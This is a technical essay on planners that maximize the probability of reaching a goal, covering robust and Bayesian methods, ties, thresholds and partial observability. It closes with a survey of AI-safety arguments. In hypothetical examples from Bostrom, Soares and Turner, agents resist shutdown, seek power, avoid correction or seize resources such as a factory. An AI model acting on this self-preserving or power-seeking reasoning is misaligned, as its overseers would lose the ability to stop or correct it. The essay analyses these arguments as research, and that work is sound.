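| Ditch | 0 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Track | V | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Base | 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the worst case V = 0.40 + 0.53 · V, so V ≈ 0.85. In the best case V ≈ 0.94. The planner can therefore guarantee a goal probability of at least 0.85 if the ranges are correct. It can also still choose between the routes: if each of the shortcut's probabilities could be off by 0.05, the shortcut would reach the goal with probability at most 0.84, below the detour's worst case.

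With 20 plans and 50 trials each, a planner of this kind ranks the plans by their lower limits. One simple lower limit, closely related to the safety margin in the previous section, is the observed rate minus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the allowed error probability. With δ = 0.05 / 20, a plan that succeeded 49 times out of 50 has a lower limit of 0.74. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.85 from the same data. Both limits are below the true value of 0.9, but the observed rate of 0.98 is above it.

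The robust version also changes the search for dead ends. Buffet's *Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs* describes the worst case as an opponent choosing the model. The opponent can forbid a transition whose lower limit is 0, but may not be able to forbid several at once. Suppose an action has three possible next states, each with a probability between 0 and 0.6. The opponent can forbid any one of them, because the other two can share the full probability. It can't forbid two, because the third would then need a probability of 1. So the agent has some chance of reaching the goal if at least two of the three next states do.

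Buffet tested the analysis on a sailing problem and on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, using 1,000 samples per action and 95% intervals. The sailing problem had no dead ends, but the robust planner still got stuck in parts of the model that behaved almost like them. Buffet had to treat every transition whose probability had a lower limit below 0.01 as one that the opponent could forbid.

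### The cost of assuming independent errors

The update above takes the minimum separately for each state-action pair. This is correct only if the probabilities for one pair don't constrain those for another. Buffet points out that if they do, treating the pairs as independent adds models that can't occur, and the planner guards against those as well.

For example, a drone flies to a site and back in a steady wind from an unknown direction. A leg succeeds with probability 0.95 with the wind and 0.85 against it. One leg is with the wind and the other against it, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 in either case. A planner that treats the wind on each leg as independent assumes a headwind both ways and reports 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. This is a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary and may lead the planner to reject the trip for an alternative that succeeds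 with probability 0.75.

The gap grows with the length of the task because the opponent can choose a new worst case at each step. A planner can avoid the gap by tracking which errors occur together, but then it can't compute the minimum separately for each state.

### Robust control for specifications

The approach extends to temporal logic. Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, compute a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying a formula under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. They combine the uncertain MDP with an automaton for the formula, as in the ordinary product construction, then convert the result into an equivalent problem and solve that.

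The independence assumption is more pessimistic in the product, which contains several copies of each state. If the planner takes the minimum separately for each copy, the opponent can make the same corridor slippery when the robot is heading to the blue zone and dry when it is heading to the green one.

*Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) handles a different kind of uncertainty, in MDPs whose transitions lead to sets of states. For instance, an action might lead to one of two rooms with probability 0.9, with no probability specified for either room alone. The method finds an optimal robust policy for these MDPs and uses limit-deterministic automata to improve efficiency.

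Worst-case planning can fail to rank policies for endless tasks. Suppose the security robot has completed 30,000 laps without entering the restricted area. The upper limit on the risk per lap is then about 0.0001, so the worst-case probability of patrolling safely forever is 0. More laps would lower the limit but never to exactly 0. If every available policy carries some risk of this kind, they all have a worst-case value of 0. Expected cost also can't rank policies when dead ends are unavoidable.

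The engineer can restore the ranking by adding a deadline. With a deadline of 1,000 more laps, the worst-case probability of safety is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Alternatively, the engineer can rule out the transition on other grounds, such as a locked door between the circuit and the restricted area. The worst-case probability is then 1, but only if the door stays locked.

### Learning the intervals

A planner can also learn the intervals as data arrive. Suilen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use either PAC intervals, which contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, or intervals with a simpler updating rule. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives the rule. Suppose the current interval for a transition runs from L to H, and n measures how much weight it carries. If the agent then takes the action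 N times and the transition occurs k times, the new interval runs from

(n · L + k) / (n + N) to (n · H + k) / (n + N),

and its weight becomes n + N.

For example, an interval from 0 to 1 with weight 10 becomes 0.82 to 0.98 after 49 successes in 50 tries. The PAC method would give a much wider interval for the same data.

The simpler rule does not guarantee that the interval contains the true probability. The 2024 paper states this, but adds that in experiments the intervals were tighter and still sound. They can't stay sound in general, because their width shrinks in proportion to 1 / (n + N), while the typical error of an estimated rate shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √N. After 5,000 tries of an action that succeeds with probability 0.9, the interval is 0.002 wide but the typical error is about 0.004, so the interval contains the true value only about one time in five.

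The paper reports a starting weight of n = 0 for its experiments. With that value, the formulas as printed set both ends of the interval to k / N, so the planner again uses a single estimate.

Suilen and colleagues report that the rule also works well when the environment may change. A high weight slows adaptation, since 50 new observations hardly move an interval with a weight of 5,000.

### Averaging over models

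Bayesian methods average over the possible models instead of planning for the worst one. They start from a prior, which gives each model a probability before any data, and update it as data arrive. The planner estimates each option's value by its average under the updated probabilities and picks the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler proposed this as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. If the prior is right, the average already allows for luck in the data, so the chosen option does as well on average as estimated.

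Suppose experience with similar plans counts as 81 successes and 9 failures. A plan that succeeds 49 times out of 50 then gets the estimate (81 + 49) / (90 + 50) ≈ 0.93 instead of 0.98. With a prior equivalent to only one success and one failure, the estimate is 0.96. Ben-Haim objects that the planner needs a source for the prior. In the example, the other plans can help, since all 20 together succeed in about 900 of 1,000 trials.

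For long tasks, the planner has to compute the probability of success under each model and then average those probabilities, instead of averaging the models first. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure that the robot's circuit is perfectly safe and thinks there is a 1% chance that each lap carries a risk of 0.001. Averaging the models gives a risk of 0.00001 per lap, which makes the probability of patrolling safely forever 0. Averaging the success probabilities gives 0.99. After 3,000 safe laps, the chance that the risky model is correct falls to about 0.05%, and the average success probability rises to 0.9995.

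This result depends on the engineer giving a positive probability to a risk of exactly 0. If the prior is instead uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of 1,000 more safe laps after 30,000 safe ones is about 0.97, but the chance of patrolling safely forever is 0. Data alone can't settle whether the risk is exactly 0.

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the Bayesian approach to learning with LTL. Their planner adds its current belief about the model to the state, so each state of the enlarged product combines an environment state, a belief and an automaton state. An action both moves the agent and produces information that changes the belief. An optimal policy in this enlarged model explores exactly as much as is useful for satisfying the LTL specification.

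There are far too many beliefs to list, so the planner searches by simulation before each action:

1. Draw a model at random according to the current belief.
2. Simulate a run in that model, updating the belief and the automaton's memory along the way.
3. Stop the run early if the automaton enters a part from which the formula can't hold.
4. Repeat many times and take the action with the highest average reward.

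On a slippery 10-by-10 grid, the method satisfied the specification "visit two places in order and never enter a forbidden area" in 99.4% of test runs after 75 training episodes. A model-free learner reached 96.8% after 125 episodes. For visiting three places in order, the rates were 99.8% and 99.5%, respectively. Without the automaton's memory in the search, the method's rate on the three-place task fell to 7.8% after the same amount of training.

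Hau and Abate also tested a cautious variant, which switches to the second-best action when the model gives the best one too high a chance of an immediate violation. Over 40 training episodes, it made 18.7 violations on average, compared with 21.5 without the switch, a difference about as large as the spread between repeated trials. As described, the variant doesn't check whether the second-best action is safer.

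They state that their reward guarantees the highest satisfaction probability, but the planner maximizes a discounted reward, and Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward on an unchanged model can guarantee this for every specification. They report how often the policies succeeded but not the success probabilities the planner predicted, so the results don't show whether its predictions were overconfident.

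In continuous environments, the belief is a set of weights on a few neural networks, each of which predicts the next state. New data raise the weight of the networks that predicted well. If every network has learned that a rare fault is practically impossible, changing the weights can't make the planner account for the fault.

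## What the agent does when success is almost certain

If the model is exactly right and the planner solves it without error, a MAXPROB agent's behavior when success is almost certain depends on its task. In some tasks the best policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, and in others the best probability is slightly lower. The agent may also be unable to observe whether it has succeeded, or the goal may have to hold forever.

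### Ties at probability 1

A robot has to open a jammed door. A push opens it with probability 0.5 and a nudge with probability 0.001. If nothing can go wrong, the robot can repeat either action until the door opens, so always pushing and always nudging both have goal probability 1, and MAXPROB ranks them equally. But pushing takes 2 steps on average and nudging takes 1,000. In about 1% of runs, nudging takes more than 4,600 steps.

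Even a policy with an infinite expected duration can tie for the highest probability of success. Suppose the robot waits one step before its first push, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. Each wait is twice as long as the last but half as likely to be needed, so each adds exactly one step to the expected time. The expected time is therefore infinite, although the door still opens almost surely.

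Side effects don't break the tie either. If demolishing the wall were also certain to succeed, it would score 1, the same as pushing. The choice would then depend on the tie-breaking rule, which may be a cost, as in the lexicographic criterion, or just the order in which the program lists the actions.

For endless tasks, *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) uses cost to choose among policies that are equally likely to satisfy the formula. Once an agent is in an accepting end component, choosing at random among the actions that keep it there already maximizes the satisfaction probability, so the method looks for the lowest-cost policy that does equally well. It excludes any action that could lead to a component where the formula fails, however low the action's cost.

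Policies can also tie when they differ only in what the agent does after finishing the task. For tasks on finite runs, Wells and colleagues show that ending the run as soon as the formula holds never lowers the satisfaction probability, and that continuing with arbitrary actions instead of ending the run leaves it unchanged. A robot that builds an object and stops therefore has the same probability of success as one that builds it and then uses up the remaining material.

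### Gains that never become too small

Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge once and would fail with probability 0.1. It can first make up to 30 inspections, each of which has a cost of 1 and halves the remaining risk. After n inspections, its probability of reaching the goal is 1 − 0.1 · 0.5ⁿ.

The highest achievable goal probability is below 1, and a MAXPROB robot carries out all 30 inspections to reach it. The first inspection raises the goal probability by 0.05, while the thirtieth prevents about one failure in 11 billion crossings. The robot would still carry out all 30 if each cost a billion, in line with the unlimited-cost theorem of Freire and Delgado.

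With a dead-end penalty D, the robot eventually stops inspecting. The nth inspection reduces the expected penalty by 0.1 · 0.5ⁿ · D, so it is worthwhile only if that amount exceeds the inspection's cost of 1. For D = 1,000, the robot stops after six inspections and accepts a risk of 0.0016, because a seventh would save only 0.78. Raising D to 1,000,000 adds only ten inspections, for a total of 16.

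If the number of inspections were unlimited, MAXPROB would have no best policy. One more inspection would always raise the probability of success, but a robot that inspected forever would never cross. A finite MDP always has a best policy for MAXPROB, but there may be none when an agent chooses from infinitely many policies.

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024), the learner maximizes an ordinary reward plus λ times a measure of progress on the specification. If the best policies are better than all others by some margin, a large enough λ puts the specification first. If policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value without reaching it, there is no margin, and the paper concludes that the learner will keep improving the measure and ignore the ordinary reward.

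That conclusion is too strong for a fixed λ, which works like the penalty D. With λ = 1,000, the inspecting robot would stop after six inspections. It holds only if the designer keeps raising λ. The paper adds that learners tend not to behave this way in practice, and that its trained policies did well on both counts.

### Acting without seeing the result

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent can't observe its state directly and receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. It keeps a belief, a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and observation. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) studies how to maximize the probability of reaching the goal in this setting.

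Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it has completed its task but can't check. Repeating the last action does no harm and completes an unfinished task with probability 0.9. After one repeat, the agent is 99.9% sure (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999).

| Repeats | Credence that the task is done | Gain from this repeat | Penalty D at which a repeat costing 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 111 |
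| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 11,111 |

A MAXPROB agent's credence that it has succeeded never reaches 1, so it always has a reason to repeat the action. A policy that eventually stops for good succeeds with probability less than 1, while one that repeats infinitely often succeeds with probability 1. An agent that could see the result would also reach probability 1, but it could stop as soon as it succeeded. An agent that is penalized 1 for each repeat and 1,000 for stopping too early repeats once and then stops.

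*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) gives an example in which a robot follows a fixed plan without observing the results. The robot has to pick up a block, and its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A pickup works with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet, so one pickup succeeds with probability 0.815. Drying the gripper first, which works with probability 0.8, raises this to 0.923.

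In their model, a second pickup can't make the robot drop the block, so adding one to the plan would raise the probability of success to 0.983, and further pickups would keep raising it. They describe support for a goal as cumulative, because several unreliable actions can together make success likely when no single one does.

#### Checking before repeating

An agent can also look for evidence of success. *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) extended the planner to include actions that gather information through imperfect sensors. If the agent's credence that it has succeeded is 0.99 and its sensor is right 95% of the time, a "done" reading raises the credence to 0.9995 and a "not done" reading lowers it to 0.84. The average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is still 0.99.

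A check therefore helps only if the agent acts differently afterwards. If repeats are harmless and free, the agent does just as well without checking. Suppose instead that each repeat spoils a finished task with probability 0.02, and the task must still be complete at the end. Repeating without checking lowers the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.979. Checking once, and repeating only after a "not done" reading, raises it to 0.998.

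Further checks can also have some value, because several "not done" readings in a row could still lower the agent's confidence enough to make repeating the action worthwhile. If checking carries no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop. With a sensor that is never wrong, a single "done" reading would make the agent certain, and all further actions would be equally good.

If the agent only has to reach the goal at some point, spoiling the result later doesn't count as a failure, so repeating an action after the task is finished can't lower the score.

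Adding a cost to each step doesn't necessarily end the repetition. In *Goal-HSVI*, Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee minimize the expected total cost until the agent reaches a target, with a positive cost for every step. This favours pushing the door over nudging it. But costs stop once the agent reaches the target, whether or not the agent knows it, so needless repeats after success add nothing to the total. To make the agent stop, the designer has to keep adding step costs until the agent declares that it has finished, and add a penalty if it is wrong.

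Partial observation also makes the best probability of reaching the goal much harder to compute. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) cites earlier results that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is known to be true. An algorithm can, however, decide whether some policy reaches the goal almost surely. If no policy does, there may be no way to find out how close to certainty the agent can get.

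### Goals that must hold forever

Suppose a security robot must never enter a restricted area, but every policy carries a constant risk of entering it at each step. The risk is one in a million under policy A and one in a thousand under policy B. Over a million steps, A stays safe with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and B with probability below 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Over an infinite run, both probabilities are 0, the same as for a policy that drives straight into the restricted area. The bridge robot would accept any sacrifice to raise its probability of success by one in 11 billion, but here the same objective gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy with a thousand times less risk.

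According to *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019), "any accident with positive probability is bound to happen at some point". This holds if the risk stays above some fixed level. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that must respect safety rules over long tasks, shows that if every safety-critical opportunity carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the risk falls over time, whether a violation is eventually certain depends on whether the risks add up to a finite total.

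For instance, if the risk at step k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0. If the risk is 1/(k + 1)², the chance of surviving forever is 1/2, so an agent that can reduce its risk this quickly has a reason to keep doing so.

In a finite MDP, as with the security robot's circuit earlier, an agent can stay safe forever with positive probability only if it can reach an end component with no risk. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) make a similar claim about systems with continuous states in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. Either the system can reach a safe region that it never leaves, or its probability of staying safe forever is 0. Systems with Gaussian noise fall into the second case because the noise has some chance of pushing them any distance.

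Their claim can fail when the safe region is unbounded. If a system's distance from danger doubles at every step, plus or minus some noise, the risk per step shrinks so fast that the system may well stay safe forever, even though no step is free of risk.

Laurenti and Lahijanian work with a finite number of steps H, which restores the ranking of the policies, as a deadline does. With H = 1,000, policy A scores 0.999 and policy B 0.37. A common method for proving safety gives the lower bound 1 − (η + β · H), where η bounds the initial risk and β bounds how much the risk grows per step. With η = 0 and β = 0.000001, this bound falls to 0 after a million steps, when the true probability of safety is still 0.37. An agent that maximized the bound would stop distinguishing between policies earlier than one that maximized the true probability.

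If the agent can recover from a violation, the planner can count violations instead. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, note that most methods return no solution when every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the task. Their method minimizes how often the robot enters a bad state in the long run and lets it continue the task afterwards. On this measure, A is a thousand times better than B.

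### Tolerances, thresholds and deadlines

In practice, the agent usually stops sooner than the objective implies. A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 may return any plan with at least 17 inspections, because the remaining 13 would together add less than that to the probability of success. For tasks with hidden success, Ho and colleagues ask for a policy within ε of the best. With ε = 0.001, repeating the action once and then stopping meets this requirement. But a tolerance doesn't favour shorter plans, so the solver may still return all 30 inspections.

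A threshold has a similar effect. Kushmerick and colleagues' planner needed a success probability of at least 0.9, so it accepted a plan with one drying step and one pickup, which succeeds with probability 0.923. It can also leave a known threat to its plan in place if the threat is unlikely enough, and with a threshold of 0 it doesn't have to plan at all.

Steinmetz and colleagues mark states that no longer matter with a "don't care" symbol. Their search gives this symbol to every state it hasn't yet examined and counts that state as a failure in its lower bound on the probability of success. If the first action leads with probability 0.95 to a state from which success is certain, and otherwise to an unexamined state, the lower bound is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the search stops and the unexamined state keeps its symbol.

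"Don't care" allows any available action, including a high-cost one. To limit effort, the planner has to minimize cost subject to the threshold, as Guo and Zavlanos do when some policy can satisfy the task. If the bridge robot minimized cost with an allowed risk of 0.001, it would do six inspections and then a seventh with probability 0.72, which would use up the whole allowance. Guo and Zavlanos note that their constraint also requires randomized policies.

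Policies that would each eventually succeed with probability 1 can differ in their chance of succeeding before a deadline. If the agent has 20 steps to open the door, pushing succeeds with probability 0.999999 and nudging with probability 0.02. Ending training episodes after a fixed number of steps creates the same kind of difference for a learning agent, since nudging would succeed in only 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

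Before the deadline, however, the agent doesn't reduce its effort. If it can't see the result of its action, it repeats the action until the last step. A budget has the same effect. In the limited-budget problems of Steinmetz and colleagues, any budget left over at the goal has no value. If the budget allows 12 inspections, the bridge robot does all 12.

### Values too close to tell apart

A learning agent can only estimate its chances of success. Errors in these estimates can change its choice if the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is small enough. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that errors of up to Λ can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most 2Λ. This is because, at worst, the errors lower the estimate for the best action by Λ and raise the estimate for another by Λ.

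Suppose Λ is 0.001 and the agent chooses among the three plans. The cheap plan is at least 0.009 worse than the others, so the agent never picks it. The careful and exhaustive plans differ by only 0.0009, so errors can determine which one it picks. If the errors are symmetrical and much larger than the gap, the agent picks each about half the time. These errors stop it from reliably pursuing the last 0.0009, but they don't make it prefer the lower cost.

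The same error affects an agent that can't see whether it has finished and must either repeat its action or stop for good. The first repeat is worth 0.009, so the agent always does it. The second is worth 0.0009, so the agent may stop or continue. With Λ = 0.0001, it would always do the second repeat too, and would always choose the exhaustive plan over the careful one.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that an agent choosing between two actions loses little when the gap between their values is much smaller than the noise, and that errors do the most damage when the gap and the noise are about the same size. Similarly, *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a large gap makes a mistake more harmful but also less likely. Both arguments hold for a single choice, but small losses can add up when the agent makes the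 same mistake thousands of times.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, show this with a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single step contributes very little to success. They stored values on a grid with cells 36 degrees wide in direction, while one step usually changed the direction by less than 0.18 degrees. With the standard update, the early policies circled the goal forever.

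The standard update gives a bad action too much credit because it assumes that the agent will act optimally afterwards. An alternative update assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take it again. This widens the gap in value between the best action and the others without changing which policies are optimal, and in the bicycle task it produced successful rides sooner.

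The earlier stalling example shows how much difference this can make. Going succeeds with probability 0.5, and stalling leads to a dead end once in a million steps. Stalling once and then going succeeds with probability 0.4999995, a gap of 0.0000005. Stalling at every step succeeds with probability 0, so the gap is 0.5. Bellemare and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1, so their proofs don't cover MAXPROB.

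## Does a limited goal limit an AI system's effort?

An agent that can't see whether it has finished, and loses nothing by repeating its last action, repeats it for as long as it can. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm, argue from this that giving a powerful system a small job to keep it in check doesn't guarantee that it will limit its effort.

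The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a limited goal may not limit an AI system's effort. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on one chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, because, Bostrom argues, it can never rule out a hallucination or a false memory. It could keep building better instruments to recount the clips, harming everyone else in the process.

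Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI transcribed as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and looks for the action with the highest expected score. That expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broom is a MAXPROB agent. Even if it calculates a 99.9% chance of success, it will keep looking for ways to use any spare resources to raise the probability. It may fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares points out that the score is bounded, since an extra bucket earns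 no extra point. The goal becomes open-ended only because the broom maximizes an expectation.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever makes its goal most probable.
2. It never assigns success a probability of exactly 1.
3. It always has a further action that would raise the probability.
4. That action costs nothing that its objective counts.

If all four premises hold, the agent never has a reason to stop. Strictly, the third premise includes the second, but they can fail for different reasons. The conclusion is only about persistence. A broom that pours one more bucket every hour is dangerous only if it also has large-scale actions that raise the probability of reaching its goal more than modest ones do.

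### Certainty and the supply of further actions

In the MDPs of the earlier sections, the agent sees its state, so on arrival at the goal its probability of success is exactly 1. The second premise therefore depends on the agent's model allowing for faulty sensors and memories, as a realistic model would. Even with such a model, rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can end the gains. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded, and each repeat cuts the doubt to a tenth. After 15 repeats, a program that stores the probability of success as a standard floating-point number rounds it to 1. A program that stores the probability of failure instead can keep recording gains for about 300 repeats. Once the stored probability of success is 1, stopping and continuing have equal value, so something else has to decide between them.

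The third premise fails if the agent has few actions. A broom that can only pour water can't build sensors. The premise also fails once a deadline has passed. If the goal is a full cauldron at noon, nothing the broom does at one o'clock can affect whether it meets the goal. Asking for a full cauldron "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because the broom can keep checking the cauldron forever after it is full without delaying when it was filled.

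Some further actions might also lower the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose an agent could seize a factory to recount its paperclips, and people might respond by switching it off. Whether this deters the agent depends on the goal. If the agent is 99.9% sure it has already made the clips, and the recount would raise that to 99.99%, being switched off would leave the clips in place and the probability at 99.9%. The agent therefore loses nothing by trying, however likely the response, unless people would also destroy the clips. If it has to make ten clips every year, being switched off would make it fail next year, so a risk of about one in a thousand is enough to outweigh the gain.

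Recurring goals are safer in this respect, but only while people can stop the agent. An agent that expected to win a conflict with those people could see them as a threat to next year's paperclips, and removing that threat would raise its probability of success.

### What the objective leaves out

The fourth premise is the easiest for a designer to change. If each bucket has a cost, the broom stops once another bucket would add less value than it costs. An agent with a dead-end penalty stops in the same way.

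But a charge per bucket covers only what the designer thought to include. Soares contrasts the broom's score with a fuller list of what Mickey cares about: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death, among other things. With those scores, raising the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0009, so Mickey would accept it only if it added less than a 0.009% chance of a flood, or less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. Even with a charge per bucket, the broom would accept any chance of either that left the cauldron full.

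### Whether trained systems maximize a probability

The first premise is the most doubtful for existing systems. Soares himself writes the broom's rule as a "sorta-argmax" because a real program has time to examine only some of its actions. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk that inspired his, defends the premise for advanced agents, arguing that once developers have removed most of the clearly bad behaviour from a system, it will act as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function.

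Even if that is right, Haddawy and Hanks's condition for MAXPROB, that all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad, is a further assumption about what the agent values. An agent that values a full cauldron at 1 and subtracts something for every bucket is just as consistent as the broom.

Training is also a poor way to instil this goal, because tiny gains in probability are slow to measure and discounting outweighs them, as explained earlier. But if training doesn't penalize wasted effort, the learner gets no signal to avoid it. Soares adds that a large system with a modest goal may contain parts that maximize something else, such as the efficiency of its memory use, so limiting the overall goal doesn't determine what the parts do.

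### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study what optimal policies have in common across many goals. They keep the environment fixed, take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and ask which actions are optimal for most of these versions.

Suppose a robot at a junction can either switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and can stay in any of them. Let the reward be 1 per step in a single state and 0 elsewhere. If the robot maximizes its long-run average reward, its best score is the highest probability of reaching that state and staying there, so this is MAXPROB with one goal state. Of the four possible goals at which the robot can stay, switching off is the best choice for one and entering the corridor is the best choice for the other three.

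The general theorem replaces the corridor with any larger set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the smaller one. A terminal state is a single outcome with no way out, so policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid it when they can reach others. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Turner and colleagues write that agents following such policies "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

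They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best discounted reward from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely starting there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ approaches 1, a terminal state has power 1/2, a state that leads to a choice of two lasting outcomes has 2/3, and one with three has 3/4. These are the average values of the best of one, two and three random draws.

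Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, the first action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the second to a state with power 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of the random reward functions, because for those the more powerful state is a detour.

The theorem supports part of Bostrom's and Soares's worry, that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown before it reaches its goal. It doesn't apply to an agent endlessly checking whether it has succeeded, because the agent here can observe its state. The robot whose goal is the second room can tell when it has arrived, so it goes there and stays.

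Turner and colleagues' theorem is also weaker for limited goals than for single states. The cauldron is full in many states of the world, including some in which the broom is off. If the cauldron will stay full, switching the broom off does not change the probability of reaching the goal. Reassigning the rewards turns "the cauldron is full" into arbitrary collections of states that nobody would choose as a goal, and each of these has the same weight in the theorem as the original. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, though they suspect that rewards without bad incentives are hard to write. They caution that their results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, while most real tasks are partially observable and learned policies are rarely optimal.

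Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes optimality by measuring power with policies that fall short of the best by at most ε. Each state then loses only a bounded amount of power, so a state that had sufficiently more power than another still has more. This does not show that a near-optimal agent will go to the state with more power.

### The suspend button

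Even an agent with a modest goal has an incentive to resist shutdown. For example, a broom tasked with filling a cauldron can't finish if it is shut down. Soares discusses two attempts to remove this incentive.

In the first, the broom also scores 1 if it is suspended after someone presses a suspend button. If it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.999 and suspend itself with certainty, being suspended is worth 0.001 more, so the broom has a reason to get someone to press the button. In the second, the designer makes both outcomes worth the same by adding a correction to the score after a press, here −0.001. The broom no longer gains by influencing the button. But Soares notes that the new objective is equivalent to assuming that nobody will ever press it. The broom would accept a software update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. In 2017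 he knew of no objective that left the operators in control, gave the agent no reason to influence them and gave it a reason to keep the button working.

### Stopping at good enough

A designer could instead change the first premise and let the agent accept any plan whose probability of reaching the goal meets a threshold. The low-effort, careful and exhaustive plans all meet a threshold of 0.99.

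Extreme plans also meet the threshold. An agent could flood the workshop, or build a MAXPROB agent and give it the task. Which plan it picks depends on how it searches. A planner that tries short plans first will probably return the low-effort one. The heuristic searches described earlier follow whichever action looks best, so they may well find the exhaustive plan first. Setting the threshold above what ordinary plans can achieve is worse, because then only extreme plans meet it.

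As the previous section explained, a time penalty ends the checking only if it keeps accumulating until the agent declares that it has finished. An impact penalty would deal with the flood more directly, but someone has to define impact so that it covers floods the designer didn't foresee. Soares lists impact measures as an open research problem, along with "mild optimization", which means giving a precise meaning to the instruction not to try too hard.

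### Sampling from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different rule and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. The announcement of her paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), begins with a maximizer that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. It might describe what a person would do in the same situation.
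2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the objective.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and choose among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This limits the risk of every kind of harm, including kinds the designer never listed. If people would do something disastrous once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000, while a maximizer does it every time if that scores even slightly higher than every alternative.

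Suppose people choose the cheap plan 90% of the time, the careful plan 9.99% and the exhaustive plan 0.01%. A quantilizer that ranks them by goal probability would choose as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | Cheap | Careful | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.98% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the agent nearly always chooses the careful plan, although nobody told it the costs. The base distribution supplies that information, because people rarely choose the exhaustive plan.

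The guarantee depends on the quality of that distribution, and it weakens as q falls. If every action in the top 1% is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick a harmful one. Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 1/10,000 at each decision has a 63% chance of taking at least one in 10,000 decisions.

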